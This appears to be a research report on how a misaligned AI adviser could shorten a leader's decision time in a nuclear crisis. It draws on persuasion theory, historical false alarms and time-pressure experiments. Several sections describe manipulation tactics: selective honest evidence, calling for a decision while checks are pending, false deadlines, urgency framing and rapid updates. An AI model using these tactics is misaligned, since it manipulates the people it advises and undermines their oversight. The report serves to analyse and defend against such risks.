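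### Persuading with accurate statements

So far the adviser has relied on the leader's trust. Economists have also studied what happens when the listener knows that the adviser wants something different. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which an adviser can say anything from models in which an adviser can withhold information but not lie. An AI could be in either position, because staff can quickly check what it reports about a radar track but not its forecast that the adversary will fire tomorrow.

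In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed an adviser whose statements the listener cannot check. They found that a biased adviser can credibly report only the broad range in which the truth lies. The adviser's reports can become more informative as the two sides' interests move closer together.

Suppose the true decision window is equally likely to be any length up to 20 minutes. The leader wants to decide exactly when it closes, and the adviser wants the decision two minutes earlier. If each one's loss is the square of the gap between the actual decision time and the time they prefer, the adviser can credibly convey only whether the window is shorter or longer than 14 minutes. The leader would distrust anything more precise, knowing that the adviser would understate the window. If the adviser wants the decision five or more minutes early, no statement about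 the window is credible. Talk alone also conveys nothing when the adviser wants the same action whatever the facts, a case given in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024).

An openly hawkish AI would have little influence through bare assertions, but it could have more by choosing which evidence the leader sees. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides what to investigate but must report the results honestly.

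The judge never convicts without an investigation, and convicts 30% of the time with a perfect one. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Anyone it incriminates is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and is still right to convict on the evidence available.

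In a nuclear crisis, the time at which the checks stop can have the same effect. Suppose the leader with the 20% threshold has an adviser that aims for a launch, reports every result accurately, and can end the discussion. Just after minute four, a warning that staff have not exposed as false reaches a 20% chance of being real, because out of every 100 warnings, 10 are real attacks and 40 are false alarms not yet exposed. If the adviser calls for a decision then, the leader launches 50 times per 100 warnings, 40 of them by mistake. At minute eight, the leader would launch 28 times, 18 of them by mistake. Stopping at minute four leaves this leader no better off on average than never launching, so the evidence gathered by then has been of no value to the leader.

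*Best Garbling is No Garbling* (Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2025) models a persuader who can both blur the evidence and decide when it stops. Delay makes the persuader worse off, and the listener acts once the evidence ends. Under fairly general conditions, the persuader does best by blurring nothing and only choosing when to stop. Brocas and Carrillo had earlier studied this kind of influence and compared it to a committee chair's power to prolong a discussion or call a vote.

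An AI adviser can shorten deliberation by calling for a decision while results are still due, even if everything it says is true. An audit that checks only whether its statements were true would miss this, so auditors would also need to compare when it called for a decision with which results were still pending. A leader can limit the adviser's influence over timing by keeping control over when the discussion ends, or by having staff set review times before a crisis begins.

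*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) examines how much a misaligned AI can help a user guess the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. The user wants to be right as often as possible, while the AI, which knows the answers, wants the user to guess "yes" as often as possible. When the AI pursues its own aim as well as it can, the user's score is at most one and a half times what it would be without the AI. If the answers are independent of one another, the user gains nothing from the AI.

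A user can still learn something from a misaligned adviser when the facts are linked. In one example with six linked facts, the user's score was about 26% higher with the AI than without it. The facts in a missile warning are also linked, because a real attack would usually appear on both satellite and radar, so a leader might still learn something from such an adviser.

In this model and in Kamenica and Gentzkow's, the listener knows the adviser's aim and how it selects its evidence. Such a listener can always disregard the advice, so on average it does them no harm. A leader who mistakes a misaligned AI for an honest one lacks this protection. Suppose the AI runs only weak checks, which expose 33% of false alarms, but the leader assumes it ran the full set, which exposes 80%. If the warning survives, the leader believes it has a 35.5% chance of being real when the true figure is 14%. A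 leader whose threshold for launching is 20% would then launch, even though the true probability is too low to justify it.

### Suspicion, second opinions and the time to check

To discount an adviser's claims correctly, a suspicious leader needs to know which way the adviser leans. A leader who wrongly expects an AI to be too cautious might act even sooner. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that bringing an adviser's preferences closer to the decision-maker's can reduce how much the adviser reveals, so a mostly aligned AI may not always be more informative than a less aligned one.

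A second adviser could expose a false deadline, for instance by pointing out that it doesn't apply to submarines. Krishna and Morgan (1999) found in *A Model of Expertise* that a single biased expert withholds substantial information from a decision-maker. According to USC, the influence Brocas and Carrillo describe also shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when people can consult several sources without too much expense or effort.

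Competition between AIs might even make up for the lack of an aligned one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a user who consults several misaligned AIs can do about as well as with one perfectly aligned AI under certain conditions, mainly that some weighted combination of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's own. Its example is a doctor consulting AIs from rival drug companies. Each AI's goal is good treatment, but with a bias towards its sponsor's drugs, and those biases cancel out if all the relevant companies take part.

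They also tested whether such combinations exist. They used one prompt to stand for a person's values and 100 rephrasings of it to stand for imperfectly aligned AIs, then had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under each. The best weighted combination of the rephrasings matched the original prompt's judgements substantially better than any single rephrasing did.

The condition could easily fail in a nuclear crisis. If every adviser leans towards acting sooner, no weighted average of their goals will match the goals of a leader who wants to use the whole decision window. Systems that learned from the same exercises or depend on the same sensor data might well lean the same way. Adding a fourth or fifth system of the same kind would give the leader more agreement without making the deadline more reliable. An adviser with a different task, such as finding reasons to wait, would help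 more.

Collina and colleagues also considered a user who tests several AIs and then relies on the best one. Governments could do this in peacetime, when there is no deadline. The guarantee depends on the tests reflecting how the AI will perform in use, which is doubtful for a system that might behave differently in a real crisis.

More advisers can also make the advice worse. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information has a downside for the adviser, each adviser may disclose less because others are present, and the decision-maker can end up worse off. On a crowded conference call, speaking takes time, and an officer who knows that the deadline is wrong may assume that someone else will mention it. Giving one named person the job of challenging every stated deadline would reduce that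 risk.

Human advisers may also adjust their advice to offset the AI's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) analyses an adviser who does this, expecting the decision-maker to consult an AI as well. A general who thinks the AI is too hasty might exaggerate the case for waiting. The leader would then hear two distorted recommendations and have to guess how far each one was from the adviser's real judgement.

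All these safeguards take time. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that the time needed to verify an AI's warning may cancel out the time saved by its speed. Even a very accurate system will occasionally report an attack that is not happening, and the reason may be unclear. If an AI delivers a warning two minutes sooner but staff need three more minutes to check it, the leader loses a minute. If staff skip the check, they save that time but rely entirely on the AI.

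Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent and induced scarcity of time. They give nuclear early warning as an example of inherent scarcity, because missile flight times are so short. An organisation induces scarcity when it pushes people to keep up with a machine. Their example of this comes from press investigations into the Israeli military's alleged use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told reporters that some reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target and that superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.

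Better sensors or forces that can survive an attack may relieve inherent scarcity, while commanders can relieve induced scarcity by changing their instructions. In nuclear decisions the two are hard to separate, because the silo deadline depends on launch plans as well as flight times. An AI that states a deadline two minutes too early adds induced scarcity to a limit that policy already partly set. A leader on the conference call would find it hard to tell how much of the time shortage was due to physics.

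Another weakness of the waiting model is that its leaders calculate the odds correctly however little time they have. *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a preprint, proposes a function in which stress, bias and sensitivity to losses increase errors of perception and inference, while more decision time reduces them. In that model, deterrence holds only while the total distortion stays below a critical threshold. If that is right, a false deadline leaves the leader with less evidence and also makes them reason less well about it. Urgency framing could then shorten deliberation even when the leader knows the true deadline, by adding stress and drawing attention to losses. A threshold would also mean that losing one minute could matter little to a calm leader but a great deal to one already close to the limit.

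## Crises in which advice or warning systems shortened or lengthened the time to decide

Generals, aides and the operators of warning computers set deadlines for leaders long before anyone proposed an AI adviser. Declassified records now make it possible to compare some of those deadlines with the time leaders actually had. Such crises offer evidence on whether leaders accept an adviser's deadline and on what has made people stop and check. They can't be used to estimate the odds that a false deadline leads to war, because there are only a handful of them, none involved AI, and each outcome had many causes.

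### 1914: deadlines from the railway timetable

Some deadlines in July 1914 were much shorter than the military situation required. On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands, and on 28 July it declared war, although its chief of staff did not expect to be able to invade until about 12 August. Diplomats could have used those two weeks to negotiate without delaying the invasion.

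In Russia, the generals argued against an option that would have left more time to decide. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July 1914, then cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II and allowed only a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. His generals objected that a partial mobilisation would disrupt the plans for a general one, and they were probably right, since they had never prepared a proper plan for a partial one. The next day the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, spent about an hour persuading the Tsar to order general mobilisation again. The chief of the general staff had told Sazonov that once he had the order he would smash his telephone, so that nobody could call to cancel it again.

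Germany's deadline followed from its war plan. The army intended to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia had finished deploying, so success became less likely with each day that Russia mobilised and Germany did not. On 31 July 1914 Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising. The time pressure was real for anyone committed to that plan, but the army had chosen the plan years earlier.

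The best-known exchange took place in Berlin on 1 August, soon after Wilhelm signed the German mobilisation order. A telegram from his ambassador in London wrongly suggested that Britain would stay neutral if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia instead. Moltke answered that the deployment of millions of men could not be improvised, and that the arrangements had taken a year and could not be changed. Chicago Boyz (2018), a blog, reproduces a dramatic version, apparently from Barbara Tuchman's popular history of the period, in which Moltke imagines the movement of 11,000 trains thrown into chaos. The core of the story comes from Moltke, who wrote it down later in 1914, after he had lost his command and had a reputation to defend.

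Historians still argue about whether Moltke was right. His General Staff had no current plan for deploying in the east that evening only because it had stopped updating its separate eastern plan in April 1913, sixteen months earlier. General von Staab, who ran the army's railway division, was outraged when he learned of the exchange after the war. According to HistoryNet, he published a book in 1925 to show that he could have moved a million troops in four armies within ten days.

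Staab was defending his department, and he had years to work out an answer that Moltke had to give on the spot. Trains alone would not have kept those armies supplied, and they would not have resolved Moltke's other objection, that the French could then attack Germany from behind.

Events later that evening are better evidence that some delay was possible. Historydraft's *Wrong Information* recounts that Wilhelm insisted the army stay out of Luxembourg until he had heard from Britain's King George V. A few hours later the king's telegram cleared up the misunderstanding, and Wilhelm told Moltke he could do what he wanted. The pause did not wreck the deployment. By his own account, Moltke had meanwhile conceded that the plan could change later, with large forces going east once the army had finished assembling in the west. Nobody asked Staab, the officer best placed to say which parts of the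 plan could wait.

A better answer from Moltke might not have prevented the war, because Britain had not actually made the offer. Levy, a political scientist who studied the choices open to each government, concluded that war was already likely when the crisis began and that leaders had some freedom to act, but not much. Moltke presented the rigidity of his own staff's plan as a fact about railways, but blaming the war on that would overstate its effect.

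### October 1962: six days before a public move

President Kennedy learned on the morning of 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear-capable missiles in Cuba that could reach American cities. By the end of his first meeting with advisers, which he secretly recorded, he was saying that the United States would certainly carry out at least the smallest air strike under discussion, on the missiles themselves. Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead.

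Nothing had forced Kennedy to decide on the first day. The CIA's deputy director estimated that all the missiles could be operational in about two weeks, and a single one sooner. That estimate set a deadline for only one option, an air strike before the missiles could be fired in response. Kennedy would also lose the initiative once the Soviet government or the press discovered what he knew. Keeping the secret gave his advisers time to argue. He followed his public schedule, met the Soviet foreign minister on 18 October without revealing anything, and later asked newspapers to hold the story.

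Kennedy's advisers changed their advice as they deliberated. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had raised a blockade as a middle course on the first evening. Llewellyn Thompson, a recent ambassador to Moscow, argued for it on 18 October, and that night Kennedy dictated a note saying that opinion had swung during the day from an air strike to a blockade. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to attack. On 19 October General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. On 21 October the general who would have commanded the air strike admitted that he could not guarantee to destroy every missile, which strengthened Kennedy's decision to choose the blockade.

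Participants in the Cuban missile crisis later thought that a quick decision would have been worse. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote in *Thirteen Days* that they would have taken a quite different and far riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. George Ball, then a senior State Department official, recalled that members of the group looked back together years later and agreed that a decision in the first 48 hours would almost certainly have been wrong.

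People tend to remember their successful decisions as better made than they were. The historian Sheldon Stern compared the recordings of the Cuban missile crisis meetings with *Thirteen Days* and found that Robert Kennedy had been much more hawkish in the meetings than in his book. But the recordings support the memoirs on the effect of time, because they show that President Kennedy favored a strike on the first day. If an adviser had persuaded him that he had to decide by that night, he would probably have ordered one.

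The blockade itself gained time. It kept further weapons out and left the air strike and the invasion available while Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, considered his answer. Its military drawback was that it left the missiles already in Cuba in place, and their crews kept working. After it began, Kennedy gained more time by letting a Soviet tanker through on 25 October. Two days later, when a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, he held back the retaliatory strike that his advisers had agreed on in advance. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles the next day.

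Neither Kennedy nor his advisers knew that Soviet forces in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which an American invasion force would have faced. They did not learn this during their long deliberation, but deliberating kept them from invading without knowing about the warheads.

### How leaders wrote about time in the two crises

In *The 1914 Case*, the political scientist Ole Holsti (1965) tried to measure how a crisis changes leaders' sense of time and choice. He applied content analysis, sorting statements by fixed rules and counting them, to messages that top European policy makers wrote in the weeks before the First World War. He coded how they treated time as a factor in their decisions, how they described the alternatives open to their own country, its allies and its adversaries, and how communication flowed among them.

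As stress increased, leaders became more concerned about time and paid more attention to the immediate future than to the distant one. They tended to describe their own country's course of action as necessary, while writing about their adversaries as though those governments were still free to choose. Each side could therefore believe that it had run out of time and that only the other side could still stop.

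Holsti later extended the comparison to the Cuban missile crisis in his book *Crisis, Escalation, War*. American leaders in 1962 also felt short of time, but they kept looking for alternatives and tried to give Khrushchev time to think. Holsti had less evidence for 1962 because Kennedy's recordings were still secret, so he relied on public documents and participants' recollections.

Counting statements cannot establish causation. A leader who has already chosen war has good reason to write that there was no choice, and in 1914 time really was getting shorter as armies mobilised. Experimenters can change a deadline while keeping the facts the same, which is impossible with archival records. Holsti did find, though, that leaders felt their options were closing, and leaders who feel this way have little reason to question an adviser who agrees and gives them a false deadline.

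### How staff ended the American false alarms

In June 1980, American warning computers reported non-existent Soviet missiles for the third time in ten days. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written just afterwards, William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, compared the American nuclear war plan with the German and Russian plans of 1914. No one could reverse those earlier plans once they had begun, and the planners only vaguely understood their consequences. Odom wanted the president to be able to respond at a time of his own choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

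False signals were common. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 conference calls about detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 3,703 routine calls. Four alarms reached the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers. None had ever reached the last level, a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

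The table lists the main alarms, including two short ones from Odom's memos to Brzezinski, *Daily Report Item* (1978) and *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

| Date | What the warning system indicated | Minutes | What ended the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1978 | A possible missile attack | 7 | NORAD found a computer mistake in a radar system |
| 3 October 1979 | One submarine-launched missile off Oregon | A few | No second radar track, and the predicted moment of impact was passing |
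| 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 missiles | Under 6, or 8 | Satellites and radars had detected nothing |
| March 1980 | Four real test missiles, one apparently heading for North America | 5 | The missiles landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | 2–3 to recognise the error, 32 to end the conference | No sensor detections, and displays that disagreed |
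| 6 June 1980 | About 2,000 missiles | 2–3 to recognise the error, 17 to end the bomber alert | No sensor detections |
| 26 September 1983 | Five missiles approaching the Soviet Union | About 5 to judge it false, over 20 to be sure | Soviet ground radars found nothing |
| 25 January 1995 | One rocket resembling a submarine-launched missile | About 8 | Its track led away from Russia |

In October 1979, one of three West Coast radars indicated that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described picking up the phone at four in the morning and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes while NORAD repeated that it had "high confidence in the system", a statement staff had to interpret. Odom thought the rules required the duty officer at the Pentagon to start another kind of emergency call, which would have brought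 in Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The officer considered it but held off after noticing that no second radar had confirmed the track and that the predicted time of impact was passing.

The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Because the object was real, an operator could reasonably be confident that the equipment was working without knowing whether anyone had fired a missile. In a 1977 White House table published by the National Security Archive, a "medium" or "high" confidence rating from NORAD immediately turns a threat assessment conference into a missile attack conference. An AI's confidence score could bring a president into the call in the same way, so staff would need to know whether it measured the chance of a detection, a missile or an attack.

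The simulated attack that caused the alarm on 9 November 1979 belonged to a software test, according to the U.S. Space Force, and nobody established how it got onto the live displays. In a 1980 letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander wrote that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault, and he did not rule out a person, a computer or both as the cause. Popular accounts usually say instead that someone loaded a training tape by mistake.

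Accounts of how long that alarm lasted also differ. In a memo forwarded by Odom (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that officers had spotted anomalies within 60 seconds and dismissed the apparent attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two figures may mark different moments in the same process.

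Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off during those minutes. The president was not on board. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's memo contradicts this, saying that commanders had activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and had not raised the alert level of any nuclear force, but he was writing to reassure Carter. Missile crews did receive a preliminary warning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

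The simulation was hard to recognise as false because it looked like a well-planned attack and appeared at several command centres at once. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that international tension was low at the time, which made officers more sceptical. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and detected none, which was the decisive evidence that the alarm was false.

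The errors of June 1980 were much cruder. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a failing 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to twos. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles and then 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that bomber crews had orders to start their engines in less than two minutes. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

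NORAD staff could not see the false numbers because the fault was in the device that turned their results into messages for everyone else. Officers at Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD and learned that its staff had no sign of a launch.

*Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs this alarm and points out that its records, too, disagree about how long it lasted. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that each June alarm had lasted about three minutes. That is close to the two to three minutes that Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, gave for recognising the error, but the conference did not formally end until 32 minutes after the first false display. In between, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as part of a routine the staff had already started, although NORAD's commander had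 by then confirmed that there was no threat.

### Two kinds of error, and the rules that followed

Hart and Goldwater identified three clues that exposed the June error: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The last two clues were missing in November 1979 because the false attack was realistic and widely displayed. A misaligned AI with the goal of rushing leaders would also produce a consistent picture, which officers could expose as false only by checking the sensor data themselves.

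The military adopted much the same rule after the June alarms. The Joint Chiefs of Staff directed that no one should move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless data directly from the sensors confirmed them, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive. NORAD got a display of what it was sending out, and the command centres kept voice lines open so that people could overrule a false display. Engineers had changed the computer program after 3 June to catch a repeat of the fault, but when the fault recurred three days later, the change did not catch it in time.

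Bombers on the ground may not have time to wait while a warning is checked, and Hart and Goldwater defended the order to start engines as a prudent precaution. They worried more that staff busy tracing stray data might fail to deal with a real attack that followed. Brown told Carter he did not want repeated false alarms to make people ignore a real warning.

A precaution that gives one side more time to decide can also alarm the other. According to the editors' notes to Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter in November 1979 about the false alert and about reports that no one had informed Carter of it. Odom dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. When journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a defence official could say only that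 he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

Hart and Goldwater also advised keeping the judgment of whether an attack is under way separate from the response to it. An AI that both scored warnings and ranked strike options would combine the two, and an error in its warning could also affect the options.

Brown insisted there was no chance that staff would take an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer data. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that the political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. He thought that if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, officers might have launched bombers or worse. Almost all the recorded alarms that staff identified as false came when nobody expected imminent war.

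### Which alarm woke Brzezinski?

One false alarm nearly reached Carter by an informal route. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary, recounted it in his memoirs as Brzezinski had told it to him. Odom called Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He told Odom to call back with confirmation of the launch and the targets, and waited to call Carter until he had it. Odom called again and put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

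Most popular accounts date the call to 9 November 1979. UPI (2019) reports that analysts saw the false attack on their monitors at 3 a.m. that day, and the National Security Archive gave the same date in 2012. But the alarm that day occurred at about 10:50 a.m. in Washington. Kimball (2019), whose article is almost identical to the one from IPS, dates the call to 3 June 1980.

The June alarm fits Brzezinski's account much better. It began at 2:26 a.m., and its conference call ended just before three. Odom listened to the conference call and described it as "Eerie", a comment quoted in a National Security Archive headline. The faulty chip also filled the screens with numbers made of twos and zeros, which is close to Brzezinski's 2,200, whereas the November simulation showed about 1,400 missiles. However, Gates blamed exercise tapes, which were part of the November alarm, so he or Brzezinski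 probably merged the two events. The figure of 250 does not match either alarm, and the account of the call to Brzezinski still rests on his memory.

If the call happened as Gates described, Brzezinski's three to seven minutes were a deadline only for launching the silo missiles. His request for a second call provided the crucial delay, even though he had already decided to recommend retaliation. The formal conference never went beyond the threat assessment stage that night, yet an aide's telephone call almost took the warning straight to Carter. A leader or aide who could question an AI directly would have another way to bypass the officers who screen out false alarms.

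### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. The computer gave it the highest grade of reliability. Relations with the United States were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a false alarm. He said later that he doubted the Americans would start a war with only five missiles and did not trust the new system. Ground radars then found nothing when missiles should have come into view. Investigators blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

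Petrov had no power to fire Soviet missiles, although popular versions often have him refusing to do so. He passed an assessment up the chain of command, which put him in much the same position as an advisory AI. Most of the details come from interviews he gave from the 1990s onwards, and his accounts vary. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a single warning could never have led to a launch, because the decision required confirmation from several systems. It is therefore uncertain how far the alarm would have gone if Petrov had endorsed it.

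Petrov also recalled that he had been at most half sure the alarm was false. He reported a false alarm anyway, which gave his superiors a reason to wait. An AI built to report its probability estimate would instead have reported a 50% chance of attack, and a leader might well have treated that as grounds to prepare a launch, even though radar was due to settle the question within minutes.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, fired to disable Russia's defences ahead of a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. He spoke to his military chiefs while radar operators followed the rocket, and after about eight minutes they could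 tell that it was heading away from Russia.

Some analysts doubt that the danger was great. A single rocket was an unlikely way to attack, especially at a time of fairly good relations, and Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, had reason to show publicly that he was in command. Whether or not he believed Russia was under attack, he waited to see where the rocket was heading, and the alarm ended without a Russian launch.

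In December, weeks before the rocket launch, Norway had notified the Russian government, but no one told the radar crews. An AI that compared new radar tracks with such notices might have ended the alarm before it reached Yeltsin.

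## Experiments on people deciding under time pressure

Each historical crisis happened only once, so nobody can know what Kennedy or Yeltsin would have done with a different stated deadline. Psychologists can get closer to an answer by giving two similar groups the same problem and telling one of them that time is short. Most of their participants are students or paid volunteers who decide within seconds and stand to lose very little. The results are therefore a better guide to whether people respond to claims about time than to how strongly a head of state would.

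### What haste and threat do to a decision

In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan tested whether people under threat look at all their options before choosing. He gave 101 students problems to solve on a computer that recorded how they went through the possible answers. Some expected electric shocks and others did not. No one had a time limit, but those who expected shocks were more likely to answer before seeing every option, and they searched less systematically. How students searched was also related to how often they were right.

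In the waiting model, a frightening warning gives a careful leader no reason to decide sooner as long as the option stays open. But Keinan's students stopped looking early even though they had all the time they wanted. An adviser might therefore shorten a leader's deliberation just by making the threat more vivid, and the leader might never reach the options at the end of a briefing.

Hurried people also weigh evidence differently. In 1974 the consumer researcher Peter Wright asked students to judge cars from short descriptions. Under heavy time pressure they relied on fewer features and gave more weight to the unfavourable ones. It is hard to say which way this would push a leader during a missile warning, because waiting could mean losing the silo missiles and launching could start a war over a false alarm. If haste makes people look for reasons to reject an option, the leader's choice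 may depend heavily on which option's drawbacks the adviser describes.

In studies of risk-taking, the effect of time pressure also depends on the task. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) had people choose between gambles with and without time pressure. Time pressure made no difference when people could only win money, but it made them more cautious when they could only lose. When a gamble mixed gains and losses, the effect depended on how the experimenters described it. Madan, Spetch and Ludvig (2015), by contrast, found that time pressure made people take more risks when they had learned the odds from experience.

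A leader facing a missile warning chooses between possible losses, so the finding about losses seems the most relevant. But it doesn't predict whether the leader would launch. A leader might see launching as the cautious choice, because it saves the silo missiles from destruction, or as the gamble, because the warning could be false. An adviser who describes either launching or waiting as the safe course could influence which view the leader takes.

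Starcke and Brand (2016) combined 32 datasets on stress and decision-making, with 1,829 participants. Stressed people made somewhat worse choices, pursued rewards more and took more risks than unstressed people. The average effect was 0.17 standard deviations (d = 0.17), which means a randomly chosen stressed person would do worse than a randomly chosen unstressed one about 55% of the time. The effect was larger (d = 0.26) in tasks that penalised risk-taking and close to zero in the others.

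In many such experiments, the stress is unrelated to the decision. Participants might choose cards while dreading a speech they have to give afterwards. Laycock, Schofield and McCall (2024), in *The effects of threat on complex decision-making*, made the threat part of the task. Their participants wore virtual-reality headsets and tried to escape from a collapsing building by repeatedly choosing one of four doors. Two of the doors offered bigger gains at first but set participants back over time. People in the threatening version learned more slowly and finished with lower scores than those in a neutral version. They also switched doors more erratically and responded more to short-term gains.

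Time pressure can also help. In one comparison in *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), hurried participants predicted the more likely outcome more often, which improved their results. Every missile warning so far has been false, so a hurried person who goes by what usually happens would treat the next one as false. *Do I have enough time?*, a study of perceived time pressure and test difficulty, proposed that people perform best under moderate pressure, which would explain why earlier studies found both benefits and harm. The same idea appears in *The impact of clock timing on VDT visual search performance*, a study of people searching a screen with a clock in view.

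People under time pressure also tend to feel less confident. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions using a search tool. Reducing the time pressure from high to low raised their confidence in their answers by 46% and lowered their stress by 42%. A leader who feels unsure might ask for more time or rely more on whoever is giving advice.

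### When the shortage of time is only a claim

In nearly all experiments, hurried participants really do have less time, whereas an adviser's false deadline changes only how much time people believe they have. DeDonno and Demaree (2008), in *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, came closest to reproducing this in a laboratory.

The Iowa Gambling Task is a card game with play money. Players draw 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Two of the decks pay more per card but also carry larger losses, so drawing from them loses money in the long run. The other two pay less per card but make money overall. Players have to learn which decks are which from their wins and losses.

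DeDonno and Demaree asked 163 students to pick each card within two seconds. They told one group that this was usually enough time to learn the game and do well, and the other that it usually was not. The first group drew about 61 of their 100 cards from the good decks, and the second about 55. The published scores imply an effect of d = 0.46, nearly three times the average in Starcke and Brand's analysis of stress. A randomly chosen student from the first group would outscore one from the second about 63% of the time.

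The researchers mentioned the shortage of time only once, before the game began, and found no sign that the effect faded over the 100 cards. In an earlier experiment by Cella and colleagues, which actually limited the time for each card, players saw repeated on-screen warnings when they were too slow. If one sentence can have a lasting effect, an adviser wouldn't need to repeat a deadline, and correcting it later might not fully undo its effect.

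The result has weaknesses as evidence about false deadlines. According to a footnote in the paper, the researchers also varied the actual time for each card, so it was not strictly equal for everyone. They doubted that this change had worked, found that it made no significant difference and left those results out. They also did not report how quickly each group chose, so the students may have thought for less time, or for just as long but less well.

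The message could also have discouraged people, since students who hear they will probably not have time to succeed may try less hard. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, a review of time limits in testing, suggests that both lower motivation and anxiety could explain why perceived time pressure harms performance. A president would be unlikely to stop trying, so lower motivation would matter much less in a nuclear crisis than anxiety would.

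Everyone in the experiment knew the real limit was two seconds, but DeDonno and Demaree changed whether people believed this was enough. The equivalent in a nuclear crisis would be urgency framing, in which an adviser correctly says that the president has nine minutes but adds that this is hardly any time. Giving the president a false figure of six minutes might have a stronger effect, because it would give the president a reason to stop at a particular moment, but it would also be easier for staff to catch.

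The original study had 163 participants, so the true effect could plausibly lie between about 0.15 and 0.77. No direct replication seems to have appeared since 2008, though two later experiments tested the same idea with other tasks.

In *Feeling rushed?* (2022), Sussman and Sekuler changed the pace of a task without changing the time for each decision. They asked 77 students to say which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows on either side of it. The pause between sets of arrows shrank from 2 seconds to 1.25 and then to 0.5. As the pace rose, the students made more mistakes, had more trouble ignoring the misleading arrows and felt more stressed. When the researchers restored the two-second pause, accuracy returned to 81%, close to the original 82%, but the stress remained.

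A real shortage of time may explain some of this, since a shorter pause leaves less time to recover and prepare. Everyone also went through the different speeds in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed. Even so, the experiment suggests a way to hurry people without mentioning a deadline. An AI that updates a leader every ten seconds instead of every minute might make the decision window feel shorter without changing its length. The leader's staff could control this by setting how often updates arrive.

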